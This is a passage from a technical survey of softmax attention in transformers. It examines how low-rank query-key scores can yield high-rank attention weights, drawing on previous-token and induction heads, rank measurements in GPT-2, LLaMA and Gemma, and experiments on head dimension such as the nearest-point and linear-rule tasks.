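Trained heads don't need a pulse in their scores. In the hand-built RoPE head, the keys next to the target score only about 3% below it, and softmax still makes the weights sharp. Cheng and colleagues plotted the sum of cosines for the rotation speeds that contribute most in each of the three models, and found a peak at distance zero. This supports the weaker claim that a peak in low-rank scores is enough for softmax to produce sharp weights. The theorem as stated, however, requires the scores themselves to have nearly the full rank that softmax would otherwise supply.

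### A helix and a mask in GPT-2 small

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses learned position vectors instead of RoPE. It has one for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions hold 90% of the variance of these 768-dimensional position vectors in GPT-2 small, the smallest version. In those dimensions, the positions trace a helix. The helix was clear in eight of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, but not in GPT-2 XL, the largest. Token vectors lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so position and content overlap little at the input.

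On an ideal helix, one step back is the same rotation and shift everywhere. A QK circuit of very low rank could use this to point each query at the previous position. But neighbouring positions on a helix are close together, as they are on the circle, where 1,024 tokens required a β of 281,000. The early previous-token heads of GPT-2 small instead point their queries along the curve, towards later positions, so that scores rise steadily with position. The causal mask removes all tokens after the current one, and the heads give a low score to any token that resembles the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

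Suppose the keys of 1,024 positions lie along a quarter of a circle, with an angle of θ = 0.0015 radians between neighbours, and the query at position i points along the tangent there. The key m steps back then scores −β sin(mθ), so near the current token the score falls by about βθ with each step back. A query pointing directly at its target key would score that key only βθ²/2 above its neighbours. If some other signal suppresses the current token, putting a weight of 0.99 on the previous one requires βθ to be about 4.6, which gives a β of about 3,000. This is roughly a hundredth of the β needed for the full circle, and the position scores have the same rank.

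Because the head suppresses tokens by comparing content, it also suppresses the previous token when that token is the same word as the current one. Even the sharpest previous-token head in GPT-2 small has trouble with two identical tokens in a row.

Loosely defined, a previous-token head is one whose average attention weight is higher at distance one than at any other distance, and 69 of this model's 144 heads qualify. Most are blurred. L2H2 and L3H3 give the previous token about three times as much weight as the next most favoured distance, while L4H11 gives it about 100 times as much. L4H11's scores have a high value at the previous token, whereas those of the earlier heads have a low value at the current token. This is probably because L4H11 combines information about the previous token that six or more blurred heads in earlier layers have already written into each token's vector.

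Kamoda and colleagues found a similar preference for later positions in GPT-2's first layer from the weights alone. They replaced each input vector with the sum of its token part and its position part, which splits every score into six terms. One term depends only on the key's position and rises almost steadily along the sequence. Another depends on both the query's and key's positions, and it oscillates but also favours nearby tokens. Together, these two terms predict head 7's average attention on real text well, but they fail for head 1, where comparisons between tokens outweigh them.

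The term that compares two tokens also contains stored pairings like those discussed for hand-built circuits. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its highest score among 50,257 possible tokens to " sap", which completes "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues tested whether high scores go to pairs that are frequent in real text, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.88 for head 7 and 0.40 for head 1. Head 7 can therefore combine a general bias toward nearby tokens with stored information about which tokens often occur together.

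At least one model without RoPE does use the direct method. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a two-layer, attention-only model. When the input contains only position vectors, one of its first-layer heads scores highest at the previous token and lower, by about the same amount, at the tokens on either side of it. Softmax then puts all the attention on the previous token. With random tokens added, the head divides its attention mainly between the previous token and the marker at the start of the text, and the two neighbours of the previous token get about 0.07 each. A second head attends most to the token two steps back but spreads its attention more widely. With position vectors alone, it puts 0.59 on that token and 0.28 on the previous one. The test sequences had only nine tokens, so they don't show how sharp the heads would stay on long inputs.

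### Interventions in GPT-2 small

Replacing the position vectors with their averages over groups of ten blurs the helix, giving ten tokens in a row the same position vector, but it hardly changes the attention patterns of the previous-token heads L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. This suggests that these heads don't read positions straight from the helix. After the change, the model can still copy short phrases from its prompt in the right order, and its performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

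The precise position signal must therefore arise inside the model. Some early heads attend almost evenly to all visible tokens. Because of the mask, the first token averages over one token and the hundredth over a hundred, so these heads' outputs change with position. Repeating a single word 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector at a later layer leaves only what varies with position. The remaining vectors form a second helix, in almost the same three dimensions as the original but with a different shape.

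Averaging this second helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, but the same change just before L4H11 has little effect. This is expected if L4H11 relies on what the earlier heads have written. In a further test, every fifth token could not attend to its predecessor in the first four layers, and L4H11's pattern failed at the affected positions.

These results are causal, but they come from a few prompts on one small model, and the interventions are broad. Blocking attention in four whole layers removes all the information that passes from a token to its successor in those layers, so the test cannot show which heads carry the signal or how many directions of L4H11's QK circuit read it.

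### Induction heads

The hand-built induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and interventions provide evidence of the same dependence in trained models. When GPT-2 small has to repeat the phrase "ninja turtle pirate" and has just written "ninja", it gives "turtle" a probability of 99%. If the attention of L4H11, a previous-token head, is redirected so that the record of "ninja" goes to "pirate", and the head's output is doubled, the model gives "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output hardly changes the original prediction. The blurred previous-token heads probably still supply the correct record, so the later layers don't depend on L4H11 alone.

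Changing the input to the two-layer attention-only model gives similar evidence. When a random pair A B occurs early in the text and A appears again, the model gives B an average probability of 0.055. If the first A is at the very beginning, where the start marker normally is, the probability falls to about seven in a million. The previous-token head in this model cannot look back from the second token to the first using position vectors alone, so B may never receive a record of A. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* leaves open whether this fully explains the drop, since the model always saw a start marker in training and may treat the first position differently in other ways.

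Repeated tokens produced exact ties in the hand-built head. A slight preference for recent positions would break them. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports such a preference in a two-layer attention-only model. The test sequences contain A B, later A C, and finally A again. When both pairs are far from the end, the model predicts B and C about equally often. When the second A is within four tokens of the final A, C becomes clearly more likely, and the induction head attends more to C than to B.

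This preference persists when the position vectors are removed, so it does not come from them. It also persists when almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads are switched off. A tentative explanation is that a head produces a shorter output when it averages over many unrelated vectors than when it averages over a few. Vectors at later positions would then differ in length from those at earlier ones, even without an explicit position signal. If this is right, the tie-breaking is a side effect of the mask rather than a learned rule.

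These experiments show where induction heads attend and how they depend on earlier layers, but not how many directions of the QK circuit they use to match tokens. The attention pattern does not determine this number, because even scores of rank two can select any key. The size of the scores is a better clue, because matching many different tokens in only a few dimensions requires very large scores. A head that matches many tokens and attends sharply with moderate scores must therefore use more than a few directions.

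Counting the active directions on a prompt has the opposite weakness. The recency tests used sequences of 13 tokens, whose queries and keys can each span at most 13 directions, whatever the rank of the weight matrices. Longer prompts raise this limit, but a large shared component can still make the count very low, as in the previous-token heads. A more informative test would be to delete directions from W_Q and W_K themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did to compress their models, and then check whether the head still finds matches for tokens that weren't used to choose the directions.

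## Measured ranks of scores and attention across whole models

Sharp previous-token heads are a minority, so we can't infer from them how softmax affects rank in a typical head. Several studies have measured rank across whole models, some before softmax and some after. Before softmax, a few directions account for most of the variance in the scores. After softmax, the same attention matrix can seem almost rank-one or seem to have many significant directions, depending on the measure.

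### A few directions hold most of the variance

Lee measured every head in five models on 256 tokens from each of five books. For each head, Lee subtracted the mean from every row of scores, which leaves the attention weights unchanged, and counted the directions needed to cover 90% or 99% of the sum of squared singular values (the variance, for short). Lee made the same count for the QK circuit, which depends only on the trained weights. The medians over heads are

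| Model | Head dimension | QK circuit, 90% | Scores, 90% | Scores, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 | 49 | 2 | 18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 | 23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 | 39 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 | 38 |

Other measurements are consistent with this contrast between high-rank weights and low-rank queries and keys. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the query and key weights of GPT-2 small have an average effective rank fairly close to the maximum of 64, though some heads fall noticeably short. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low stable ranks for the queries and keys in every layer of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

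Lee argues that the text, not the weights, concentrates the scores, and points out that the number of directions counted at 90% stays at 10 or 11 in all three models with a head dimension of 128. But the count at 99% rises from about 20 to about 39 when the head dimension doubles. The number of weaker directions therefore grows with the head dimension, and these directions matter after softmax.

These counts include scores that the models never use. The companion paper *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) confirms that the table covers all pairs of tokens, including those the causal mask hides. On average over three models, ten directions hold 94% of the variance in the full table but 85% in the visible triangle. Part of this gap probably comes from the edge along the diagonal, because cutting a table into a triangle can by itself raise the rank.

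Both papers are preprints by a single author. The first paper's abstract gives the number of heads as 5,888, but the five models it lists have 2,928. The larger number matches the companion paper's count for 16 models.

### What softmax does to a small error in the scores

Lee then kept only the strongest directions of the scores, applied softmax, and summed the absolute differences between the new and original attention weights in each row. The ranges below cover the medians for the five models.

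| Directions kept | Average row | Worst row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31–0.46 | 0.90–1.31 |
| 20 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.52–0.84 |
| 40 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.16–0.39 |

Half of each number is the share of attention that moves to other tokens. Ten directions account for at least 90% of the variance in every model, but keeping only those ten moves 15% to 23% of the attention to other tokens in an average row and about half or more in the worst row. Lee's formulas for this test apply softmax to all 256 keys without a mask, so the figures may differ for the attention the models actually compute.

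Lee describes the result as low-rank structure that survives softmax. This can only mean that the weights computed from the reduced scores resemble the original weights. The attention matrix doesn't have to have rank 10, because softmax can turn scores of rank 10 into weights of any rank.

Variance is a poor guide here because it counts all differences between scores equally, whereas softmax responds mainly to differences near the top of a row. Suppose half of 256 keys score 10, the other half score −10, and each query adds 6 to the score of its target, one of the keys in the upper half. These additions contribute only 0.14% as much to the sum of squares as the split between the halves, but they raise the target's share of attention from less than 1% to 76%. A head with 64-dimensional keys could only approximate the additions, and the approximation would contribute about 0.7% as much to the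 sum of squares as the split. Adding 6 to the score of a key in the lower half instead would barely change the attention weights.

Much of the variance in the scores also can't add rank. The companion paper shows a LLaMA head whose table of scores has vertical stripes, because some keys score high or low for every query. The first token stands out most, at about 6.1 above the row average, compared with 1.5 for a token's score with itself. Adding a constant to a column of scores multiplies the matching column of exponentials by a constant, which doesn't change the rank. A head with strong stripes can therefore have highly concentrated scores whether its rows of attention differ a lot or hardly at all.

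Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, give an example of two score matrices with the same singular values but different attention matrices. Each score matrix covers 1,024 tokens and has a single nonzero singular value of 2 ln 1024, or 13.9. In the first, one diagonal entry is 13.9 and all other entries are zero. That token gives 99.9% of its attention to itself, the others attend evenly to everything, and without a mask the attention matrix has rank 2. In the second, all scores are equal, so the attention matrix has rank 1.

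Lee does prove a bound on the error from cutting the scores to r directions. It starts from a useful inequality: the absolute differences in a row of weights add up to no more than the largest change in any score of that row. If no direction puts more than a share b/√n of its squared length on a single token, the differences are at most

(b/√n) · (σ_(r+1) + σ_(r+2) + …)

where the σ's are the discarded singular values. Lee measured a median b of 2.5 to 5.6. The trouble is that the bound adds up singular values, not their squares. If centred scores have a typical size of 1, their squares add up to 65,536 for 256 tokens, and the weakest 2% of that is 1,311. The discarded singular values then sum to at least 36, which makes the bound at least 5.7, although the differences can never exceed 2. Lee expects the bound to tighten on longer inputs because of the factor 1/√n. But for scores of a fixed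 typical size, the singular values grow in proportion to n if each direction keeps its share of the variance, so the bound would get looser. The direct measurements are the better evidence.

### How much of the head dimension real inputs need

The QK circuit has no dominant directions, so Lee concludes that no fixed projection can compress it and that the projection has to change with every text. In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fixed projections on seven trained models, with mixed results.

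They split each head's QK circuit into its singular directions, at most d of them, and give each direction an importance of

σ · √(v_Q · v_K)

Here σ is a direction's singular value, and v_Q and v_K measure how much tokens from sample inputs vary along that direction on the query and key sides. The method keeps the most important directions until they cover a chosen share of the total importance, and deletes the rest without retraining.

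RoBERTa-base is a text model with twelve layers and a head dimension of 64. Keeping an average of 29 directions in its last four layers lowered its result on a question-answering test from 83.0 to 82.9, while applying the same rule in layers 4 to 7 lowered it to 52.2. As few as 100 sample inputs were enough to choose the directions in the last four layers, and directions chosen on one set of questions also worked reasonably well on another. Contrary to Lee's conclusion, a fixed projection can therefore remove more than half of the directions in these layers, but it can't in the other layers, at least with this method.

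Choosing directions by singular value alone worked badly. On a second test, where the unmodified RoBERTa scored 70.8, cutting directions in layers 4 to 7 by singular value gave 20.7, while the data-based rule gave 59.8 with about ten fewer directions per head. A direction with a large singular value can still have little effect if the tokens hardly vary along it.

Sanyal and colleagues claim, less convincingly, that the method can also predict which layers are safe to cut. They call layers 6 to 8 of ViT-B, an image model, the most redundant, but the same threshold saves three times as much computation in layers 0 to 2 as in layers 6 to 8. Since all layers have the same dimensions, the threshold must have removed more directions in the early layers. The choice of layers 6 to 8 therefore seems to rest on the accuracy measured after the cut.

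The rule can also undervalue directions that heads depend on. If all queries have the same value along a direction but the keys differ, the rule gives that direction zero importance, even though it gives each key a base weight that softmax does not cancel. With rotary embedding, a direction can matter even when the queries and keys are both constant along it. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that such a direction adds a distance-dependent bias, but reason that deleting it loses no information about content. However, this bias produces most of the attention pattern in the previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues found.

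That might explain some of the damage in Llama-2-7B, which uses rotary embedding. Cutting layers 4 to 7 raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 8.11, while cutting layers 8 to 11 raised it only to 5.58. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make a model this uncertain, so lower is better.) We can't tell from the experiment whether layers 4 to 7 contain more previous-token heads.

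### Singular values of trained attention matrices

The best-known claim about the attention matrix itself is that it is approximately low-rank after training. Wang and colleagues made this claim in 2020 to justify Linformer, a faster form of attention. Whether it holds for a given head depends a great deal on how one measures rank.

Li and Yao computed the singular values of the attention matrices for all 144 heads of GPT-2 on 12 documents of 1,024 tokens. They reported the stable rank, which small singular values barely affect, and the entropy rank, which is much more sensitive to them. The entropy rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum, so it equals r for a matrix with r equal nonzero singular values. The median stable rank was 1.18 and the median entropy rank was 314, although the scores have rank at most 64.

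Three idealised heads help to interpret these numbers.

| Head, 1,024 tokens, causal mask | Stable rank | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to all visible tokens | 1.9 to 2.8 | roughly 100 |
| All attention to the previous token | 512 | 1,023 |
| 70% to the first token, 30% to the previous token | 1.18 | about 820 |
| Median GPT-2 head (Li and Yao) | 1.18 | 314 |

Attention sinks are a likelier cause of the low median stable rank than evenly spread attention, which would give a higher stable rank. Many heads have an attention sink, meaning they send much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. When most rows put a large weight on the same token, that token's column produces one very large singular value. In the third head of the table, this value accounts for 85% of the sum of squared singular values, so stable rank barely reflects the thousand or so other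 directions that still carry the previous-token pattern.

Some of the entropy rank comes from the causal mask. The attention mechanism in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Pasqualetti and Guo, 2026) allows a comparison because it doesn't exponentiate its similarities. In small models trained on 128-token stories, the similarity matrix had an average entropy rank of 2.3 to 9.6. Masking it and rescaling its rows raised this to about 40. The rough estimate used in the table gives about 32 for equal weights over 128 tokens, so the mask can account for most of the increase. In GPT-2, the mask alone would give about 100, a third of the measured median. The rest must depend on the scores and how softmax changes them, though this contribution and the mask's don't simply add up.

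Li and Yao's theory doesn't explain the medians. It replaces each score matrix with a diagonal one that has the same singular values, and predicts that attention keeps a few strong directions while the others fade. For GPT-2, these diagonal stand-ins have a median stable rank of 27.5, which is 23 times too high, and a median entropy rank of 95, which is three times too low. Li and Yao note that the overall distributions of singular values are still fairly close at 1,024 tokens. This can happen because the distribution counts every singular value equally, and most are small in both cases.

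Pasqualetti and Guo tested whether the weaker directions matter by reducing the rank of attention in a trained softmax model with two layers, four heads per layer and a head dimension of 32. Perplexity rose from 8.67 to 10.6 at rank 33 and to 49.7 at rank 3. They must have reduced the rank after softmax, because the scores already have rank at most 32 and a limit of 33 would not have changed them. The model evidently uses more directions of attention than its scores have.

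The cut is a harsh test because the best low-rank approximation of an attention matrix can contain negative weights and weights on later tokens, and because the model had no chance to adapt. Pasqualetti and Guo stress the second point. A model they trained from the start with two-dimensional queries and keys reached 9.41, far better than the model whose attention they cut to rank 3. The two-dimensional queries and keys limited the scores to rank at most 2, but softmax could still raise the rank of the attention weights.

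### Does softmax raise rank outside artificial examples?

Some researchers assume that the rank limit on the scores also applies to the weights. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) states that an unmasked attention matrix has rank at most d, but the Vandermonde example disproves this. Wong knows that softmax can raise rank to any value but expects only a slight increase in practice.

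Wong bases this expectation on the softmax bottleneck, a known limitation of language models' output layers. When a d-dimensional vector determines the scores of all words, the bottleneck limits the table of log-probabilities to a rank of at most d + 1. The probabilities themselves can still have full rank, as the attention weights in the circle example do. The bottleneck is therefore not evidence that softmax leaves rank nearly unchanged.

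In Wong's experiments, tiny attention layers memorised databases with a higher estimated rank than their own, although Wong expected that the ranks would have to match. Wong trained 3,947 pairings of layers and databases to complete facts. When the highest score counted as the answer, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorised databases with an estimated rank of 80. When the right answer needed a probability of 0.75, the database's rank could be three to four times the layer's, and at 0.95 it could be one to two times. The true ratios may be smaller, because Wong's estimates are upper bounds for the databases and lower bounds for the layers. The experiments also concern the model's output, so they don't directly test attention.

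The measurements already described allow a more direct test of attention in heads at both extremes. The test counts the singular values above one half, which is half the size of those in an ideal previous-token pattern. Veličković and colleagues found heads in the Gemma 2B model whose scores span a range of only 2.3. If every row of such a head stays within this range, the largest weight in each row is at most ten times the smallest, and the squared weights in row i sum to at most about 3/i. Over 4,000 tokens these sums total at most 27, so at most 107 singular values can exceed one half. That is less than half of the head dimension of 256, so Wong's expectation holds for a head like this.

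It fails for L0H7, the sharpest previous-token head that Cheng and colleagues found in Gemma-7B, which has the same head dimension. On real text, this head gives the previous token an average weight of 0.904. If a row has weight w on its target, its squared differences from the ideal row sum to at most 2(1 − w)², which is no more than 2(1 − w). Over 6,000 tokens, the squared differences therefore total at most about 1,160. Each singular value that falls from 1 to below one half requires a squared difference of at least 1/4, so at most about 4,640 can fall that far. At least 1,300 of the attention matrix's singular values remain above one half, five times the maximum rank of the scores. On random tokens, where the average weight is 0.999, the same calculation gives more than 5,900 singular values above one half.

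Most heads lie between these extremes. At Gemma 2B's average range of 5.7, the first argument gives no useful limit, and the second guarantees nothing unless the average weight on the target is at least about 0.88. A head can combine both kinds of behaviour, like the one that gives 70% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the previous one. Its largest singular value is about 22 and most of the others are 0.3, so its numerical rank is 1 with a threshold at 5% of the largest and over 1,000 with a threshold at 1%. But only the 30% carries information from each token's predecessor, so the count at 5% leaves out the directions that distinguish the rows.

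## Training experiments that vary the head dimension

Language models appear to lose little from a small head dimension, but standard transformers with small heads fail at tasks whose inputs vary in many independent directions. Softmax can turn a small head's low-rank scores into high-rank attention weights, but it can't recover information that the queries and keys leave out.

### Heads and head dimension in BERT

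Most transformers set the head dimension to the length of the token vectors divided by the number of heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared three versions of BERT-large, a 24-layer text model, on two tasks. Each version had 336 million parameters. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and in MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. SQuAD is scored with F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

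| Heads | Head dimension | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

The drop of 0.44 points in F1 is larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.08 to 0.15, but it is small for a fourfold cut in head dimension. The number of heads also quadrupled, so the comparison can't show which change caused the drop.

In another set of models, Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the length of the token vectors at 512 and varied the number of heads and the head dimension independently, which lets the number of parameters grow.

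| Heads | Head dimension | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 130 million | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 142 million | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 8 | 128 | 168 million | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 218 million | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 16 | 128 | 218 million | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 32 | 128 | 319 million | 90.95 | 84.9 |

Increasing the head dimension from 32 to 64 helped a good deal and added only 12 million parameters, but increasing it from 64 to 128 helped very little. In a model with eight heads of dimension 128, doubling the head dimension had almost the same effect as doubling the number of heads, and both added the same number of parameters. The gains above 64 dimensions therefore look like those from any increase in model size. Increasing the head dimension also increased the dimension of the values, not just the queries and keys, so even the gain from 32 to 64 may not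 come from better attention scores.

The language models had six layers and took inputs of up to 256 tokens. Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the head dimension at 32 and the token vectors at 256 numbers, and varied the number of heads from 4 to 70. These models predicted text better than standard models with the same number of parameters and token vectors of up to 512 numbers. Their results kept improving with more heads, whereas under the standard rule with 256-number token vectors, results got worse beyond 16 heads, where the head dimension falls below 16.

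### Matching the head dimension to the sequence length

Bhojanapalli and colleagues advise setting the head dimension to the sequence length, because a narrower head can't reproduce every possible attention table. But their own language models did well with a head dimension of 32, an eighth of the sequence length, which is evidence that heads don't need to be that wide.

BERT's results don't single out the sequence length either. Most of the pretraining used inputs of 128 tokens, for which a head dimension of 127 is already enough to produce any positive attention table. F1 nevertheless rose more between 128 and 256 dimensions than between 64 and 128. (Longer inputs in the rest of the training might explain some of this.)

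The advice is impractical for today's long inputs. With 131,072 tokens and token vectors of 8,192 numbers, a head dimension equal to the number of tokens would give W_Q and W_K more than a billion weights each in every head. Without rotary embedding, most of the added dimensions would also be useless, because the QK circuit is an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix and its rank can't exceed 8,192.

*Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) compares the largest versions of well-known models from 2017 to 2024. The token vectors grew from 512 numbers in the original transformer to 18,432 in Google's PaLM, while the head dimension stayed between 64 and 256. These models work well, so language modelling evidently doesn't require heads that can produce every attention table. But their success doesn't show that 128 dimensions is the best choice. Amsel and colleagues know of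 no experimental evidence for the standard rule, which is built into common software libraries.

### Finding the nearest point

Amsel and colleagues built a task for which the head dimension matters a great deal. The input consists of a point y and N points on the unit sphere in L dimensions, where L is also the dimension of the token vectors. The layer must return whichever of the N points is nearest to y.

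One head with d = L can do this. For points x and y on the unit sphere,

|x − y|² = 2 − 2 x · y

so the nearest point has the highest dot product with y. If W_Q and W_K are multiples of the identity matrix, the scores are these dot products times β. As β grows, the head puts almost all its weight on the nearest point and returns it. The same weights work for any number of points.

Narrower heads do much worse, even with only two candidate points at right angles to each other. The proof allows each head to use all of y and to apply any function to y and to d numbers computed from each candidate, so the result covers rotary embedding, ALiBi and any replacement for softmax.

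How many heads a layer needs depends on the permitted error. Returning the average of the two points, without looking at y, gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Amsel and colleagues prove that if d is at most L − 3 and the error must be below c/(L + 1), for a certain constant c, the number of heads has to exceed a constant times

2^(L − (d+1) log₂(2L/d))

With the original transformer's L = 512 and d = 64, the exponent is 252. With d equal to half of L, the exponent is slightly negative, so the bound gives no information. The number of heads grows exponentially with L if d is a fixed fraction of L below one half and if the permitted error shrinks as L grows.

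For a fixed error ε, the bound is weaker. The required number of heads grows polynomially in L, roughly like L/d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. This part of the theorem applies only if L is more than about 15 times d. Amsel and colleagues argue that polynomially many one-dimensional heads are also enough.

An exponential bound holds at a fixed error for a target that is more complicated and far less natural than finding one nearest point. This target adds and subtracts 2L² + 1 nearest-point functions with different biases. About that many full-width heads can approximate it to any accuracy. With narrower heads, the mean squared error stays above 1/40 unless either the number of heads or the size of the output weights is exponential in L − d.

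### Why many narrow heads don't add up to a wide one

Eight heads of dimension 64 have as many query and key coordinates as one head of dimension 512. If each handles a different 64 coordinates, their scores add up to the full dot product. But each head applies softmax to its own scores before the layer adds the outputs. At large β, if five heads score x₁ higher and three score x₂ higher, the layer returns five eighths of x₁ plus three eighths of x₂, even if the full dot product is larger for x₂. At small β, the combined weights follow the total score more closely, but they are no longer sharp. The task requires adding the scores before softmax sharpens them, and only the wide head does this.

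A single narrow head is a poor judge. For two random candidates, a head that compares d of the L coordinates picks the nearer one with a probability of about

1/2 + arcsin(√(d/L)) / π

This is 62% for d = 64 and L = 512, and 54% for d = 128 and L = 8,192.

To prove the lower bound, Amsel and colleagues quantify this weakness for two candidates, where the answer depends only on the sign of (x₁ − x₂) · y. They expand this function in spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The expansion needs many high-frequency waves because the sign jumps. Since no direction is special, the function's strength is spread evenly over all waves of the same frequency, and the number of these waves grows quickly with L. A head that uses only d directions of the candidates can match only a small share of them.

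A second layer can help by taking a majority vote. Amsel and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that uses one-dimensional heads to find the nearer of two points. The number of heads grows as L³/ε². The construction needs extra coordinates that label the two points, so that the second layer can count the votes and retrieve the point with more of them. They conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with d below L can handle every number of points, however many layers it has. Nobody seems to have proved this, and a counterexample would mean that depth can make up for narrow heads.

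### Why this doesn't contradict the selection results

A head with two-dimensional keys can select any one of 1,024 tokens if the keys lie on a circle, and d of order log n is enough for sparse patterns in general. The proofs rely on choosing the queries and keys, or the inputs that produce them, to suit the desired pattern. In the nearest-point task, the same weights have to work for every input. The points can lie in any of L directions, and W_K must reduce each point to d numbers in the same way, whichever differences between points turn out to matter.

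If d is below L, W_K maps at least L − d directions to zero. Two points that differ only in those directions have the same key, so they get equal scores for every query, however large β is. Softmax can raise the rank of the attention matrix, but it still gives these two points equal weights.

The QK circuit's rank is too low here relative to the dimension of the token vectors. The rank of the score matrix does not matter, because two candidates and one query give a single row of scores, which has rank one at any head dimension. Researchers call both limits the low-rank bottleneck, but only the limit on the score matrix involves the sequence length.

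Induction heads can match 50,000 tokens in 64 dimensions because a matching token scores much higher than the others. When L = 512, the dot products of y with two random candidates typically differ by about 0.06. Projecting the vectors onto 64 random directions and rescaling typically changes that difference by about 0.17, which is enough to hide it. But a token that matches a record of itself scores about 1 higher than the others, so an error of 0.17 hardly matters.

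### Training on the nearest-point task

Amsel and colleagues also trained standard transformers, with feedforward layers and normalisation, on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the model had to return the farthest point, because the nearest would be the point itself. They varied the head dimension while keeping the number of parameters per attention layer constant, and repeated this with about 8 and 64 times as many attention parameters.

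With one layer, only a head dimension of 64 gave accurate results. Even 128 heads of dimension 32 failed. With three or five layers, narrow heads did better but were still much less accurate than full-width heads. The best model with narrow heads was no more accurate than a one-layer model with a single full-width head, although it had five layers and at least 80 times as many attention parameters. This comparison leaves out one group of five-layer models that seemed to train poorly.

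The score matrices in this experiment were 16 by 16, so their rank could not exceed 16 even with full-width heads. A head dimension of 32 therefore did not limit their rank, and the failures must have another cause. The one-layer models with full-width heads learned almost exactly the expected solution. Their QK circuits were close to the identity matrix times a number below −1,000, which gives the farthest point the highest score and makes softmax very sharp.

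More points made the task harder for narrow heads but not for full-width ones, as the conjecture predicts. Adding six coordinates for position labels helped the narrow heads only a little, although the majority-vote construction relies on such labels. The construction shows that suitable weights exist for two points, but training may not find similar ones.

### Learning a linear rule from examples

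Narrow heads also struggle with a widely studied task in which the model has to predict a new point's dot product with a hidden vector w. Before the new point, the prompt lists example points x₁, x₂ and so on, each followed by its dot product with w. Since w changes with every prompt, the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

Amsel and colleagues reran the original code for this task, changing only the length of the token vectors and the number of heads. The points had 20 coordinates and the models had 12 layers. With token vectors of 48 numbers, models with 1 or 2 heads (48 or 24 dimensions each) were much more accurate than models with 8 or 16 heads (6 or 3 dimensions each) and the same number of parameters.

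As with BERT, the number of heads and the head dimension changed together. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* avoids this by keeping eight heads in a six-layer model and varying the head dimension and the length of the token vectors. Across a range of model sizes, the error stayed high until the head dimension came close to the number of coordinates of the points, and was low above that. The number of heads therefore can't explain the high error.

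### Full rank without long queries and keys

An unrestricted QK circuit removes the bottleneck but needs more weights. For token vectors of 256 numbers, it has 65,536, while a circuit of rank 32 has 16,384. Structured matrices can have a much higher rank for the same number of weights. *Customizing the Inductive Biases* tests two kinds of these matrices.

In its simplest form, a block tensor train multiplies two block-diagonal matrices, with a fixed shuffle of the coordinates between them. For 256 coordinates, the first matrix mixes them in 16 groups of 16. The shuffle then sends each member of a group to a different new group, and the second matrix mixes the new groups, so every input coordinate can affect every output coordinate. The two matrices have 8,192 weights together, half as many as the rank-32 circuit, and their product can have the full rank of 256.

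A multi-level low-rank matrix is the sum of a low-rank matrix over all the coordinates, one over each half, one over each quarter, and so on. Assigning 8 of the 32 dimensions to each of four levels gives a rank of up to 8 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 120, with the same 16,384 weights as the rank-32 circuit.

Both structured designs helped with the linear-rule task. In one comparison, eight standard heads failed even with token vectors of 512 numbers. One full-width standard head succeeded at that size, and eight heads with block tensor trains needed only 256 numbers. For points with 64 coordinates and token vectors of 256 numbers, both structured designs had smaller errors than one or eight standard heads using the same amount of computation. The structured designs still apply softmax to their scores, so the improvement comes from comparing the inputs better.

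### When several narrow heads are better

The advantage of wide heads on these tasks seems to conflict with Adler's earlier finding that several narrow heads can recognise more stored pairings than one wide head. In the smallest successful layers, the heads had only 5 to 24 dimensions. For N items with vectors of L numbers, the best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to N/L.

In the nearest-point task, a single rule applies to every pair of vectors and uses all L directions, so dividing the directions among heads splits up each comparison. Adler's pairings share no rule, so dividing the pairings among heads reduces interference without splitting up any comparison. Each head needs only a few dimensions because it has a limited set of known items to recognise.

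Adler also checked whether the advantage persists when the layer has to pass on information from the partner. With 64 items and vectors of 16 numbers, a single head's error stayed high as its dimension grew, while four or more heads succeeded. With vectors of 32 numbers, there was less interference and one head was competitive. At small total dimensions, it could beat 16 very narrow heads. Several heads also did better in a full transformer block that used GPT-2's token vectors and had to retrieve one item from its input.

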